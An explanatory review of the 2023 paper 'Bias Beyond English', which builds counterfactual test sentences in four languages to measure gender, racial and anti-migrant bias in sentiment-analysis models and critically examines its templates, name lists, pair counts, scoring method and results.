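# "Bias Beyond English": counterfactual tests for gender, racial and immigrant bias in sentiment analysis in four languages

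## What the paper asks and the English test it builds on

Sentiment analysis is the automatic rating of how positive or negative a text is. Companies use it on product reviews, blog posts and comments to learn what customers think. Governments use it to follow public opinion on policy, and health researchers use related methods to study loneliness and depression. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists these uses alongside more contested ones, such as tracking public feeling about the government for intelligence or policing.

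*Bias Beyond English* (2023), by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Adam Lopez, Roi Blanco and Diego Marcheggiani, studies whether such ratings depend on which people a text mentions. The authors built sets of test sentences in Japanese, simplified Chinese, German and Spanish. They used these and an older English set to look for gender bias and, in every language except Chinese, for racial or anti-immigrant bias. With the same type of model, amount of training data and kind of text, models in the other languages tended to show more bias than models in English. In every language, models first trained on a large body of general text were less biased on average than models without that training, but they still showed some bias.

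### Why a shifting rating can do harm

A sentiment rating usually informs a further decision. A company may sort complaints by rating, or average the ratings of thousands of reviews and act on the result. Suppose customers describe the same poor service at two shops, but the reviews of one shop mention that the assistant was Turkish. If the software rates those reviews lower for that reason, the shop looks worse than the other and the assistant may suffer for it, although its customers were no harsher. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, give the example of a customer-support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's.

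The woman in that example is the speaker, and the Turkish assistant is someone she mentions. Mohammad distinguishes between a system misreading what members of a group write and misrating what anyone writes about them, for instance by marking texts that mention African Americans as angrier. *Bias Beyond English* and the English test it builds on examine only how systems rate text that mentions a group. A system could pass both tests and still do badly on text that Black Americans or Turkish Germans write themselves.

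### Changing one word

Counterfactual evaluation tests a model for bias by changing one thing about the person in a sentence and checking whether the model's rating changes. The paper's example replaces "boy" with "girl" in "The conversation with that boy was irritating". Both sentences describe the same irritation, so a model without gender bias should rate them the same. Comparing real reviews that mention men with real reviews that mention women would reveal less about bias, because the two sets differ in many other ways.

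The choice of replacement matters because the new word may change more than gender. Replacing "boy" with "woman" would also change the person's age. "Lady" would also change the level of formality, and "sister" would add a family relationship. If the rating then dropped, nobody could tell which change had caused it. Even "boy" and "girl" are not a perfect match, since English speakers call grown women "girls" more readily than they call grown men "boys". Test designers can get close to a pair that differs only in gender, but they seldom find an exact one.

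When a model rates two sentences differently and they differ in only one word, that word caused the difference. This doesn't show where the model's reaction to the word came from, which could be the reviews it trained on, other text it saw earlier, or the training method. A single pair also doesn't show whether the model reacted to the group or to some other property of the word, such as its rarity. For this reason, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call a model biased only when its ratings shift systematically over many pairs.

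*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Goldfarb-Tarrant co-authored, casts some doubt on how much this precaution helps. It used controlled edits to artificial résumés and found that language models selecting job applicants could react about as strongly to edits unrelated to race or gender as to edits of race or gender. Part of what a counterfactual test measures may therefore be general brittleness. Brittleness alone should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, so a consistent lean against one group is harder to attribute to it, although a few rare group words could also produce a lean.

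A result that shows no bias carries less weight than one that shows bias. The test can detect the biases it is designed to measure, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that it cannot rule out others.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The English test set dates from 2018. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad, both at the National Research Council Canada, wrote that most earlier work on such biases had examined one or two systems at a time, and that no shared benchmark existed. They built the test set from eleven templates, which are sentences with slots to fill. Seven have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word. The boy and girl example comes from one of these, "The conversation with (person) was (emotion word)". The other four are neutral and have only the person slot, as in "I saw (person) in the market".

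Sixty expressions can fill the person slot. Twenty are matched phrases such as "my son" and "my daughter". Forty are first names, half of them common among African Americans (Latisha, Darnell) and half among European Americans (Katie, Harry), with equal numbers of female and male names. The words for the emotion slot come from *Roget's Thesaurus* and form two lists, one for feelings ("furious", "miserable") and one for situations ("irritating", "heartbreaking"). Each list has five words each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each emotional template therefore yields 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences and each neutral one yields 60, for a total of 8,640.

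They used the corpus to test systems entered in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a research contest to build software that rates tweets. The English systems they examined scored each text from 0 to 1, either for the intensity of one emotion or for valence, meaning how positive the text is overall. Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of results. The organisers gave teams the corpus as a second test set without saying where it came from, and explained its purpose only after the contest, so no team could tune its system to look fair.

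The authors compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system for gender and 144 for race. Each race pair consisted of the average score for the twenty African American names and the average for the twenty European American names. The authors then used a paired t-test to check whether each system's average difference was distinguishable from zero. Some of the 438 tests would have come out significant by chance, so the authors divided the usual 5% threshold by 438.

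By this strict standard 167 of the 219 systems, or 76%, rated the two genders differently, and 186, or 85%, rated the two races differently. The direction depended on what the system was rating:

| Score | Systems | Gender: higher for women / higher for men / no significant difference | Race: higher for African American names / higher for European American names / no significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
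| Anger | 46 | 21 / 13 / 12 | 28 / 7 / 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 / 23 / 11 | 29 / 12 / 5 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 / 8 / 12 | 7 / 30 / 8 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 / 16 / 12 | 35 / 5 / 6 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 / 9 / 5 | 4 / 29 / 3 |

Most systems gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with African American names, and higher joy and positivity scores to sentences with European American names. The gender results were less consistent. On valence, the score closest to ordinary sentiment analysis, more than twice as many systems favoured women as favoured men, so a "gender bias" in this literature is often a bias against men.

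Among systems with a significant gender difference, the average gap was small, at most 0.03, or 3% of the range, and for race it was closer to 1%. Changing one word could produce a much larger gap in a single pair, up to 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether a consistent gap of under 3% matters in practice, since that depends on the application.

The 219 systems are not 219 independent pieces of evidence, because many of the fifty teams must have entered several of the five contests, probably with much the same software each time. A system counted as having "no significant difference" was also not necessarily fair. On the four emotion scores, the systems without a significant gender difference had larger gaps on individual pairs than the systems with one, but those gaps, around 0.04 in each direction, cancelled out. Most of these systems had also done poorly on the tweets. An average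 near zero can hide a lot of erratic behaviour, which is a problem for any test that reports an average.

The corpus could not show where the biases came from, but the organisers' own baseline gave a hint. It was a simple classifier whose only input was which words occurred in a text, and it was trained only on the contest's training tweets. It also showed small differences by gender and race, so some of the associations must have come from those tweets.

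None of this describes current software, because many entrants used support vector machines or LSTM networks, which large language models have since displaced. Researchers still use the corpus, though. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave all 8,640 sentences to four language models of roughly one to eight billion parameters and asked each for an intensity score from 1 to 100. Swapping names still reveals differences in newer models. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between first names to fill a blank. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were whiter, older, more popular and less stereotypically male, and the preference depended heavily on the surrounding sentence.

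### From English to four languages

The corpus was in English, and so was most of the work that followed, even though Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say sentiment analysis has spread to hundreds of languages. They cite a 2014 paper on building lists of positive and negative words for all major languages, which is better evidence that engineers could build such systems than that companies were using them. Still, the imbalance hardly depends on the exact number. The authors suggest that a lack of test sets partly explains it, and they set out to supply some.

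The work began in industry, while Goldfarb-Tarrant, a doctoral student advised by Lopez at the University of Edinburgh, was an intern at Amazon in Barcelona from August 2021 to January 2022. According to her résumé, she worked on multilingual transfer learning for sentiment analysis. Blanco and Marcheggiani were at Amazon. The paper appeared in July 2023 in *Findings of ACL*, a publication of the Association for Computational Linguistics. By then Goldfarb-Tarrant had become head of safety at Cohere, a company that develops language models. The paper presents its main question as one that an engineer might face before releasing a system, but the authors trained their own models on public data, so the results do not measure any Amazon product.

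They asked two questions. The first was which biases appear in other languages, compared with English. They could not use the 2018 results for English, because those systems scored tweets from 0 to 1, while the new ones rate text in five steps from very negative (1) to very positive (5). They therefore trained new English models in the same way as the others. Such consistency is often missing, and Goldfarb-Tarrant's doctoral thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024), attributes many of the field's contradictory results to minor differences in how studies measure bias.

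The second question was how pre-trained models affect bias. A pre-trained model is a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text before it is trained for a particular task. "Bias Beyond English" uses BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million adjustable numbers, in a separate version for each language. Each version was fine-tuned, or trained further for one task, on Amazon product reviews with their star ratings. The paper also tests distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, because they take less computing power to run and are therefore common in real products. The comparison model is a much simpler classifier trained only on the reviews.

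Pre-training could plausibly make a sentiment model either more or less biased. General text contains much more about men, women and minorities than product reviews do, and a model may learn prejudices from it that it would not learn from the reviews. But a small set of reviews can contain misleading coincidences. If a word for an ethnic group appears in three reviews and all three are angry, a model trained only on that set will treat the word as a negative sign. Pre-training gives the model other evidence about what the word means.

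The paper tests Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish because each had public review data for training a sentiment model and together they cover three language families. German and Spanish are both Indo-European, like English. The same collection of reviews also includes French, which the paper leaves out. Requiring public review data limits how far the results generalize, because a language with many public rated reviews is already well resourced. The paper describes its experiments as a simulated low-resource setting, but it doesn't test the languages with the least data, where engineers have the fewest ways to check a system.

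## How the test sentences were made in four languages

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built their test sets by translating the templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Putting "him" or "her" in the person slot of the conversation template gives a gender pair in English, and its translations give a pair in each of the other languages:

| Language | Gender pair | What the template requires |
|---|---|---|
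| English | The conversation with him / her was irritating | Person word in the object form |
| German | Das Gespräch mit ihm / ihr war irritierend | Person word in the dative case |
| Spanish | La conversación con él / ella fue irritante | Emotion word in the feminine, to agree with *conversación* |
| Chinese | 跟他 / 她的谈话很令人生气 | No change of form |
| Japanese | 彼 / 彼女 ("he" / "she") in the person slot | Emotion word in the passive form |

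The emotion words do not match exactly across languages. German *irritierend* usually means "disconcerting" rather than "annoying", while the Chinese phrase means "makes one angry". Both sentences in a pair contain the same emotion word, so this mismatch cannot create a gender gap on its own. But it can affect how large a gap is possible, because a sentence that already has the lowest rating cannot be rated lower.

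### What the grammar required

English words change form so little that Kiritchenko and Mohammad could put almost any person word into any slot. They only had to make small corrections, such as changing "she" to "her" after a verb and "a" to "an" before a vowel. The other languages needed more rules, except Chinese, which has no grammatical gender and does not change the form of its words.

In German, "he" is *er* as the subject of a sentence, *ihn* as a direct object and *ihm* after *mit* ("with"). Articles also change with the case and gender of the noun. German has three genders, which don't always match the person's sex. For example, *das Mädchen* ("the girl") is neuter. The German templates therefore specify the case of each person word.

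Spanish adjectives agree with their noun in gender and number. In the conversation template, the adjective describes the conversation, so it stays the same whoever the person is. In a sentence about how someone feels, it changes with the person, so an angry man is *enfadado* and an angry woman is *enfadada*. Spanish also expresses some emotions with "to be", others with "to have", and a few with either. "I am angry" can be *estoy enfadado* or *tengo un enfado*, literally "I have an anger", and the emotion word changes with the verb. The authors had to record which verbs each emotion allows. For Japanese, they also distinguished between active and passive forms of the emotion words.

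One template was rewritten for Chinese for a different reason. The English version reads "(person) found himself/herself in a (emotion word) situation". Chinese doesn't use reflexive pronouns this way, so a literal translation would have been grammatical but odd. The Chinese template instead means roughly "(person) experienced a (emotion word) event".

The two sentences in a pair sometimes differ in more than one word, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that they differ in only one. In English, "he found himself" becomes "she found herself". In Spanish, the adjective can change along with the pronoun, as when *enfadado* ("angry") becomes *enfadada*. This matters most for the paper's baseline model, which uses only information about which words occur and would normally treat the two forms as unrelated. If angry reviewers in the training data happened to use one form more than the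 other, the model could show a gender gap caused by the adjective rather than the word for the person.

### Naming a minority and leaving the majority unnamed

"Bias Beyond English" tests for gender bias by pairing male and female terms in all four languages. No pair includes a non-binary or gender-neutral term, so the test cannot detect bias against people whom neither term in a pair describes.

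The tests for race and migrant status in "Bias Beyond English" required deciding which groups face prejudice in each country. For German and Japanese, the researchers drew on government data, material from non-governmental organisations, and scholarship. Their sources include Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, a United Nations rapporteur's report on racism in Germany, and an academic book on Japan's minorities. They took identity terms such as "Turk" and "Korean" from these sources, and acknowledge that such terms sometimes conflate race with country of origin. They found no equivalent resources for Chinese, so the Chinese set covers only gender and cannot show whether Chinese models have racial bias.

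Each minority term needed a matching term for the majority. The obvious choice, "the German", can sound odd because speakers rarely name a group that listeners already assume. Linguists call such a group unmarked. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four English sets of paired sentences meant to reveal stereotyping, and found some that name the majority in ways hardly anyone would write, such as one about "little white Drew". A model might react to such a phrase because it is strange, regardless of what it has learned about white people.

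Markedness was one of many faults that Blodgett and colleagues catalogued. Others included spelling mistakes, pairs that changed several things at once, and sentences that did not express a real stereotype. Their title comes from a test, supposedly about race, that begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon. In samples from the four sets, the share of tests with none of these faults ranged from 0% to 58%. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues followed the recommendations of Blodgett and colleagues, and argue that many of the faults cannot arise in a sentiment test. This is fair, because a sentiment test doesn't require deciding which sentences express a stereotype. It only assumes that both sentences in a pair deserve the same rating.

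Naming a majority group sounds unnatural, so the authors usually paired the minority term with an unmarked one. In the German conversation template, *dem Türken* ("the Turk") replaces *ihm* ("him"). Both versions sound natural, but they differ in more than whether they name a nationality. *Dem Türken* is a noun with an article, while *ihm* is a pronoun and far more common in ordinary German than *Türken*.

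Further comparisons, which the paper does not report, could show which of these differences lowers a rating. Replacing *ihm* with *dem Nachbarn* ("the neighbour") would show the effect of using a noun instead of a pronoun. Replacing it with *dem Schweden* ("the Swede") would show how a model rates a foreign nationality that attracts less prejudice in Germany. If "the Swede" lowered the rating as much as "the Turk", the model would be giving lower ratings to foreigners in general, or to any sentence that mentions a nationality.

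The problem is worst for the baseline model. If *Türken* never occurred in its training reviews, the model would have no information about the word. The test would then in effect compare a sentence containing *dem* with one containing *ihm*, and any difference would have nothing to do with Turks. Blodgett and colleagues recognise that naming both groups produces unnatural text, while naming only one makes the comparison uneven. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had a good reason for their choice, but it makes the German and Japanese race results harder to interpret than the gender results, where both sides of a pair are marked.

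### The Spanish names

The Spanish sentences use first names to represent migrants and non-migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues generally avoided names because a name also suggests a person's class, gender, birthplace and age. Blodgett and colleagues had also warned that nobody had tested how reliably names indicate a person's group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made an exception for Spanish because they believed earlier research supported the Spanish name lists. The English set also uses names, which it inherited from the 2018 corpus.

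The Spanish lists come from *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), a study of whether bias in a model's internal word representations predicts bias in the software that uses them. An appendix gives fifteen "European-Spanish" names, such as Agustina and Joaquín, and twenty "Migrant-Spanish" names, such as Yamileth and Brayan. It cites *Prestigio y estigmatización de 60 nombres propios en 40 sujetos* (Salamanca and Pereira, 2013) as the source of both lists.

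That study took place at the University of Concepción in Chile and did not ask about migration. Its participants were 40 first-year speech therapy students aged 18 to 22. The researchers chose 60 names that they expected to be prestigious, stigmatised or neutral. They asked the 21 women about female names and the 19 men about male names. The students picked names that would make friends laugh at you, names that would make you popular, and names that suggested high or low social class. All 19 men linked Byron to low class, and 19 of the 21 women said the same of Shirley. The students agreed less about the prestigious names. Only six women linked Julieta to high class, though none linked it to low class and each could pick only six names per category.

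In their earlier paper, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues relabelled the names from class to migrant status, reasoning that the two are closely correlated. "Bias Beyond English" concedes that the names partly conflate the two and calls this acceptable for its purposes. That understates the difficulty, because the names reflect how Chilean students judge the class of other people in Chile, while the translator of the Spanish sentences came from Spain and the paper describes the training reviews as matching that dialect. People in Spain may well associate Brayan or Yamileth with Latin American migrants, but Salamanca and Pereira provide no evidence of this. The Spanish test is better described as a test of bias against names that some young Chileans consider low-class, which may overlap with bias against migrants in Spain.

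Many of the stigmatised names are also English in origin, including Sharon, Jason and Justin. Justin represents the white majority on the English list but migrants on the Spanish one. In product reviews, names like Britney and Jason may refer mostly to singers and film characters, so a model's response to them may not reflect bias for or against any social group.

A second Spanish version of the corpus shows how much the results depend on the choice of names. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) translated the same eleven templates and contrasted Latino names with Anglo ones, taken from records of babies born in the United States in the 1990s. It treats Anglo names as the majority, whereas English-derived names mostly represent the minority in "Bias Beyond English". A Spanish model that scored sentences with English-sounding names more negatively would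 therefore appear biased against migrants in "Bias Beyond English" but biased in favour of a minority in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*.

### Translation and checking

The authors worked with native speakers of each language. The Japanese translator had professional experience, and the other three had training in linguistics. Developing the process took about a week, and translation took about four hours per language. The translators put naturalness ahead of literal accuracy, as long as the sentiment stayed the same.

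The authors then generated sample sentences covering the combinations of template, emotion word and person word, and reviewed 200 per language by hand. They corrected the templates, the words and the rules for combining them, and repeated the whole procedure once. Reviewing 200 sentences is a reasonable way to catch a faulty template, because the fault recurs in every sentence the template generates, but it is less likely to catch an error in one rare combination. The authors used no other human annotators, so nobody measured whether readers found a German sentence as negative as its Spanish or English counterpart.

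The translators came from Japan, Germany, Spain and mainland China. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say this matches the training reviews but may limit conclusions about other dialects, such as Latin American Spanish, or about text in traditional Chinese characters.

### How many pairs there are

The paper gives the following sizes and describes them as numbers of counterfactual pairs:

| Language | Gender | Race or migrant status |
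|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3,340 | 2,004 |
| Chinese | 4,928 | none |
| German | 3,200 | 5,236 |
| Spanish | 4,240 | 6,360 |
| English | 2,880 | 5,760 |

The English figures are probably numbers of sentences, not pairs. Each gendered phrase or name appears in seven emotional templates, with twenty emotion words for each template, and in four neutral templates, which makes 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 sentences. The twenty gendered phrases therefore give 2,880 sentences and the forty names give 5,760, which together make up the whole corpus. If each sentence were matched with only one partner, there would be only 1,440 gender pairs and 2,880 race pairs.

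The Spanish figures fit the same reading. They equal 20 × 212 and 30 × 212, which would mean 212 sentences for each of twenty gendered phrases and thirty names. Removing five respellings, such as Yeison for Jason, from the earlier lists of fifteen and twenty names also leaves thirty. The Japanese figures equal 20 × 167 and 12 × 167, which would mean that the race test uses only six pairs of terms. The Chinese figure and the German race figure do not divide as neatly, perhaps because different person words have different numbers of grammatical variants.

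If the figures do count sentences, the average difference between paired ratings stays the same but is computed from half as many pairs. The sets would still be comparable in size to the four benchmarks that Blodgett and colleagues examined, which range from 120 pairs to about 4,200. But the sentences are less varied than the number of pairs suggests, because thousands of them repeat the same eleven templates with a few dozen words. If a model reacts oddly to one template or name, the oddity recurs in hundreds of pairs.

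### What happens when the wording changes

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested how much a template's exact wording affects the measured bias. They reworded templates from four kinds of English bias test while trying to preserve the meaning. The measured bias fell by as much as 81% in one test and rose by as much as 162% in another.

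The fall occurred in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the rise in a test of how models fill in a missing word. Neither test involved sentiment analysis. Each had a single original template, with three or four rewordings, so changing one sentence pattern could shift the whole result.

The sentiment experiment used the seven emotional templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues translated. Seshadri and colleagues wrote 40 variants, such as "(person) is feeling (emotion word) due to the situation" for "The situation makes (person) feel (emotion word)". They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to rate sentiment, and tested for each template whether its ratings of sentences about men and sentences about women had a statistically significant difference. The model rated sentences about men more positively on six of the seven original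 templates and showed no significant difference on the seventh.

Thirteen of the 40 variants led to a different conclusion from their original. In nine, a significant preference for men disappeared; in three, a preference for men appeared; and in one, the preference switched to women. Three of the conversation template's six variants lost the effect, so it was among the less stable templates.

This is milder than the paper's title suggests, since 28 of the 40 variants still favoured men and only one favoured women. A small change in the underlying gap can also make a result gain or lose statistical significance. Some variants changed more than the wording. One replaced "(person) feels (emotion word)" with a sentence about dealing with a situation, which uses a different list of emotion words. The experiment suggests that the direction of a given model's bias is fairly stable when averaged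 over several templates, but that a result from any single template is not.

Comparisons between models may be less reliable. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, made small changes to two other English bias tests and found that the ranking of models changed. The same edit could raise the measured bias of one model and lower that of another. So although "Bias Beyond English" gives every model the same sentences within each language, the ranking might change if those sentences were reworded.

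Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite Seshadri and colleagues' finding as one about "other templates" and recommend that future studies test several paraphrases of each template. They did not do this themselves, although the finding covers the English originals of their own sentences. The finding also matters for their comparison between languages, because every translation rewords a template. The Chinese version of the "found himself" template differs from the English at least as much as many of the 40 variants differ from their originals, so some of the gap between two languages could come from the wording alone.

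## How bias was scored and what the models did

For each pair of test sentences, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues take the model's rating of the sentence about the privileged group and subtract its rating of the sentence about the minoritised group. The aggregate bias score is the average of these differences over all N pairs:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the rating of the privileged sentence in pair i, and mᵢ is the rating of the minoritised sentence. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so B can range from −4 to 4. A positive score means the model rates sentences about the minoritised group lower on average, and a negative score means the reverse. Men count as the privileged group in the gender tests, so a model biased against men has a negative score.

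### What an average can hide

Suppose a model rates 100 pairs and gives both sentences the same rating in 88 of them. In the other 12, the minoritised sentence gets one point less. The bias score is 12 × 1 / 100 = 0.12. A second model gives both sentences the same rating in 97 pairs, but in the other three the minoritised sentence gets 1 and its counterpart gets 5. Its score is 3 × 4 / 100, which is also 0.12.

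"Bias Beyond English" uses these two cases to explain a shaded band in its results chart. It describes the band as 3% of the total range, which is 0.12 on a scale with four points between the lowest and highest ratings. It calls the choice arbitrary and warns that a score inside the band may still be unacceptable. Which of the two models does more harm depends on the use. A company that averages thousands of reviews would get the same distortion from both, but for one that only follows up on one-star reviews, the second model would be worse because it turns praise into complaints.

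"Bias Beyond English" reports the variance of the differences alongside their average. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so large changes count for much more than small ones. It is about 0.11 for the first model and 0.47 for the second.

Errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did in some of the 2018 systems. Imagine a third model that lowers the rating from 5 to 1 in ten pairs and raises it from 1 to 5 in ten others. Its average is zero, the same as that of a perfectly fair model, although it has reversed its verdict in a fifth of the pairs. The variance is 3.2, which reveals that something is wrong but not what. A confusion matrix gives the detail by counting how often each combination of ratings occurred:

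| Rating of privileged sentence | Minoritised: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Pairs with equal ratings lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Counts below the diagonal are pairs in which the minoritised sentence got the lower rating, and counts above it are pairs in which the privileged sentence did. The two tens in the corners are the errors that cancelled each other out.

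The matrix doesn't show which rating was correct. A useless model that rated every sentence 3 would have all its pairs on the diagonal. The paper prints its matrices as coloured grids without numbers, and the colour scale varies across models and languages. A dark cell in one grid may represent fewer pairs than a pale cell in another, so the grids are much better for comparing patterns than amounts.

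Whole-number ratings also add some noise. If changing a word makes a model slightly less favourable, a sentence well inside the range for a 4 keeps its rating, while one near the bottom of that range drops to a 3. Only the average over many pairs can give a sense of how large the shift is. The systems in the 2018 English study gave continuous scores, which showed slight shifts directly.

### The models and their training reviews

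"Bias Beyond English" compares three types of model, trained separately in each language. The baseline is a linear support vector machine that uses only which words occur in a text. The second is BERT with an added output layer that starts with random values; the whole model was then trained on the reviews. The third is DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, trained in the same way. No comparable distilled model was found for Spanish, so the comparison covers fourteen systems across the five languages.

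"Bias Beyond English" trained each model five times and combined the runs by majority vote. This is a standard way to reduce the effect of chance, but it hides how much bias varied between single runs, which the paper does not report. That variation matters because a company would often deploy a single trained model. The authors also saved versions of each model at different stages of training to see whether bias grew or shrank. They found no clear trend and reported only the version from the point where training had levelled off.

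*The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes the collection that supplied the training data. For each language, it has 200,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for development and 5,000 for testing. The reviews date from November 2015 to November 2019. Each star rating makes up exactly a fifth of the collection, so a model cannot do well by always guessing the same rating.

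Each language has the same number of reviews, but the amount of text differs. "Bias Beyond English" describes them as 200-word reviews, but Keung and colleagues report averages of 179 characters for English and 208 for German, or roughly 30 words. Japanese reviews average 101 characters and Chinese ones 51, although a character in these languages carries more meaning than a Latin letter. The products reviewed also differ, and a disproportionate share of the Chinese reviews are of books.

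Keung and colleagues also removed every review containing a word that did not appear in at least 20 other reviews. Such a filter tends to remove uncommon first names and words for ethnic minorities, which matters most for the baseline because it learns only from the reviews.

The models differed considerably in how well they rated ordinary reviews. The paper measures this with the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it predicts a given rating with the share of reviews with that rating that it finds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing among five equally common ratings would score about 0.2.

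| Language | Baseline | BERT | Distilled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.61 | none |
| German | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that all their models perform on a par with the best results for this task, which is fair for BERT but not true of the baselines, and the Japanese baseline is especially weak. For comparison with BERT, Keung and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on the same collection and got between 55% and 63% of ratings exactly right in these five languages, even with the review's title and product category as extra input.

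Part of the reason may be that Japanese and Chinese have no spaces between words. A word-count model needs another program to split the text first, and Keung and colleagues distributed the reviews unsplit. "Bias Beyond English" does not describe how the baseline handled this. If the baseline split the text badly, it could have left pronouns joined to the characters around them and treated each combination as a separate word.

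Amazon lists the review collection used to train these models as deprecated and no longer hosts it. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, the *Dataset Card for The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* describes it as defunct and inaccessible because of a decision by the data providers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues released their test sentences, code and trained models, so other researchers can still run the test on those models or on new ones. But without a private copy of the reviews, they cannot repeat the training or check how often a word like *Türken* appeared in the reviews.

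### Which models were biased, and against whom

The baseline was the most biased type of model in every language. This was true for gender and, where the authors tested it, for race or migrant status. BERT and its distilled version had scores closer to zero. English models tended to be less biased than models in the other languages.

The paper shows its bias scores only in a chart, without printing the values, but the chart's range gives rough limits on them. The gender axis appears to run from about −0.4 to 0.1, so no model can have had an average bias against women much above 0.1, while some may have had a much larger bias against men. The race axis appears to run from about −0.2 to 0.8. A score of 0.8 would be severe, equivalent to a fall from 5 to 1 in one pair out of five. But the axis also has to leave room for the variance, so the highest average may be well below 0.8.

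Bias against men is less surprising in sentiment analysis than it would be in software that guesses people's occupations. "Bias Beyond English" points out that men are stereotypically associated with prestigious jobs, which favours them in occupation guessing, but also with violence and aggression, which can lower a sentiment rating.

"Bias Beyond English" describes the result as consistent with earlier work and cites Thelwall (2018), *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*. That study is weak support because it compared how accurately one program rated hotel and restaurant reviews written by men and by women. It found men's sentiment harder to detect because they expressed it less explicitly. A program can be less accurate on reviews by men without rating sentences about men any lower. The valence results of Kiritchenko and Mohammad are a closer precedent, since most of the systems they tested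 rated sentences about women as more positive.

The confusion matrices show that the types of model also differed in how they were biased. On the Japanese race pairs, the baseline frequently changed a neutral rating to a very negative one when the sentence mentioned a minority. Japanese BERT made many smaller and more varied changes, but it was still biased because, on balance, they lowered the ratings of sentences mentioning minorities.

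The German baseline was more extreme. When a minority term replaced the unmarked one, the baseline's rating went from very positive to very negative, the largest change the scale allows. German BERT more often moved from neutral to negative. It also made more errors in the opposite direction, rating the minority sentence higher, which reduced its aggregate score.

Some of the improvement in German therefore comes from opposite changes cancelling out. If 20 pairs in 100 drop by one point and 10 rise by one point, the score is only 0.10, although the model has treated 30 pairs unequally. BERT's smaller errors are an advantage over a model that rates praise as condemnation, but the fall in its aggregate score overstates how much more consistently it treated the two groups.

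Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report that, in all the languages, baselines repeatedly flip particular ratings, while pre-trained models' ratings shift in more varied ways.

### Why a word-count model would flip the same ratings

The paper does not explain this regularity, but it likely results from how a linear model calculates ratings. In a common version, each word has a fixed weight for each of the five ratings. For each rating, the model adds up the weights of the words in a sentence, then chooses the rating with the highest total.

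Suppose "very positive" has a total of 1.0 for one German sentence, "very negative" has 0.8, and the other three ratings have much lower totals. Replacing *ihm* ("him") with *dem Türken* ("the Turk") subtracts the weights of one word and adds those of two others. If this raises "very negative" by 0.3 and leaves "very positive" unchanged, the rating jumps from 5 to 1. The swap has the same effect on the totals in any sentence, whatever the template or emotion word. The rating will therefore also jump from 5 to 1 wherever "very positive" was ahead of "very negative" by less than 0.3 and no third rating was close behind.

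The model treats the five ratings as separate labels in this calculation, so its prediction can drop from 5 to 1 without passing through 4, 3 and 2. The test sentences are also much shorter than most reviews, so one word makes up a larger share of the total. If the emotion word is rare in product reviews, the rating may depend almost entirely on words such as "with", "the" and "him". The German baseline's jumps in rating might then have little to do with what reviewers wrote about Turks.

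In BERT, the effect of a word depends on the words around it. The same swap can lower the rating of one sentence, leave another unchanged and raise a third, which would produce the more scattered pattern in the matrices. BERT's output layer also treats the ratings as separate labels, so its milder errors probably come from representing the sentence more accurately.

Someone with the trained baseline could check this explanation by testing whether the weights of the person words predict which ratings flip.

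### Whether pre-training deserves the credit

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes sentiment models less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly writes in her thesis that transfer learning within one language "generally improves fairness". In the paper's experiment, fine-tuned BERT models had lower aggregate bias than word-count models trained on the same reviews. However, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from pre-training, because BERT also uses word order and context, which the word-count models ignore.

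BERT is also much more accurate than the baseline. A model that rates reviews inaccurately is likely to react erratically to irrelevant words, including words for people. From the baseline to BERT, the F1 score rises by 0.24 in Japanese but only 0.14 in Chinese. If accuracy explained most of the reduction in bias, gender bias should have fallen more in Japanese than in Chinese. Readers can compare the two changes in bias only roughly without the values behind the chart.

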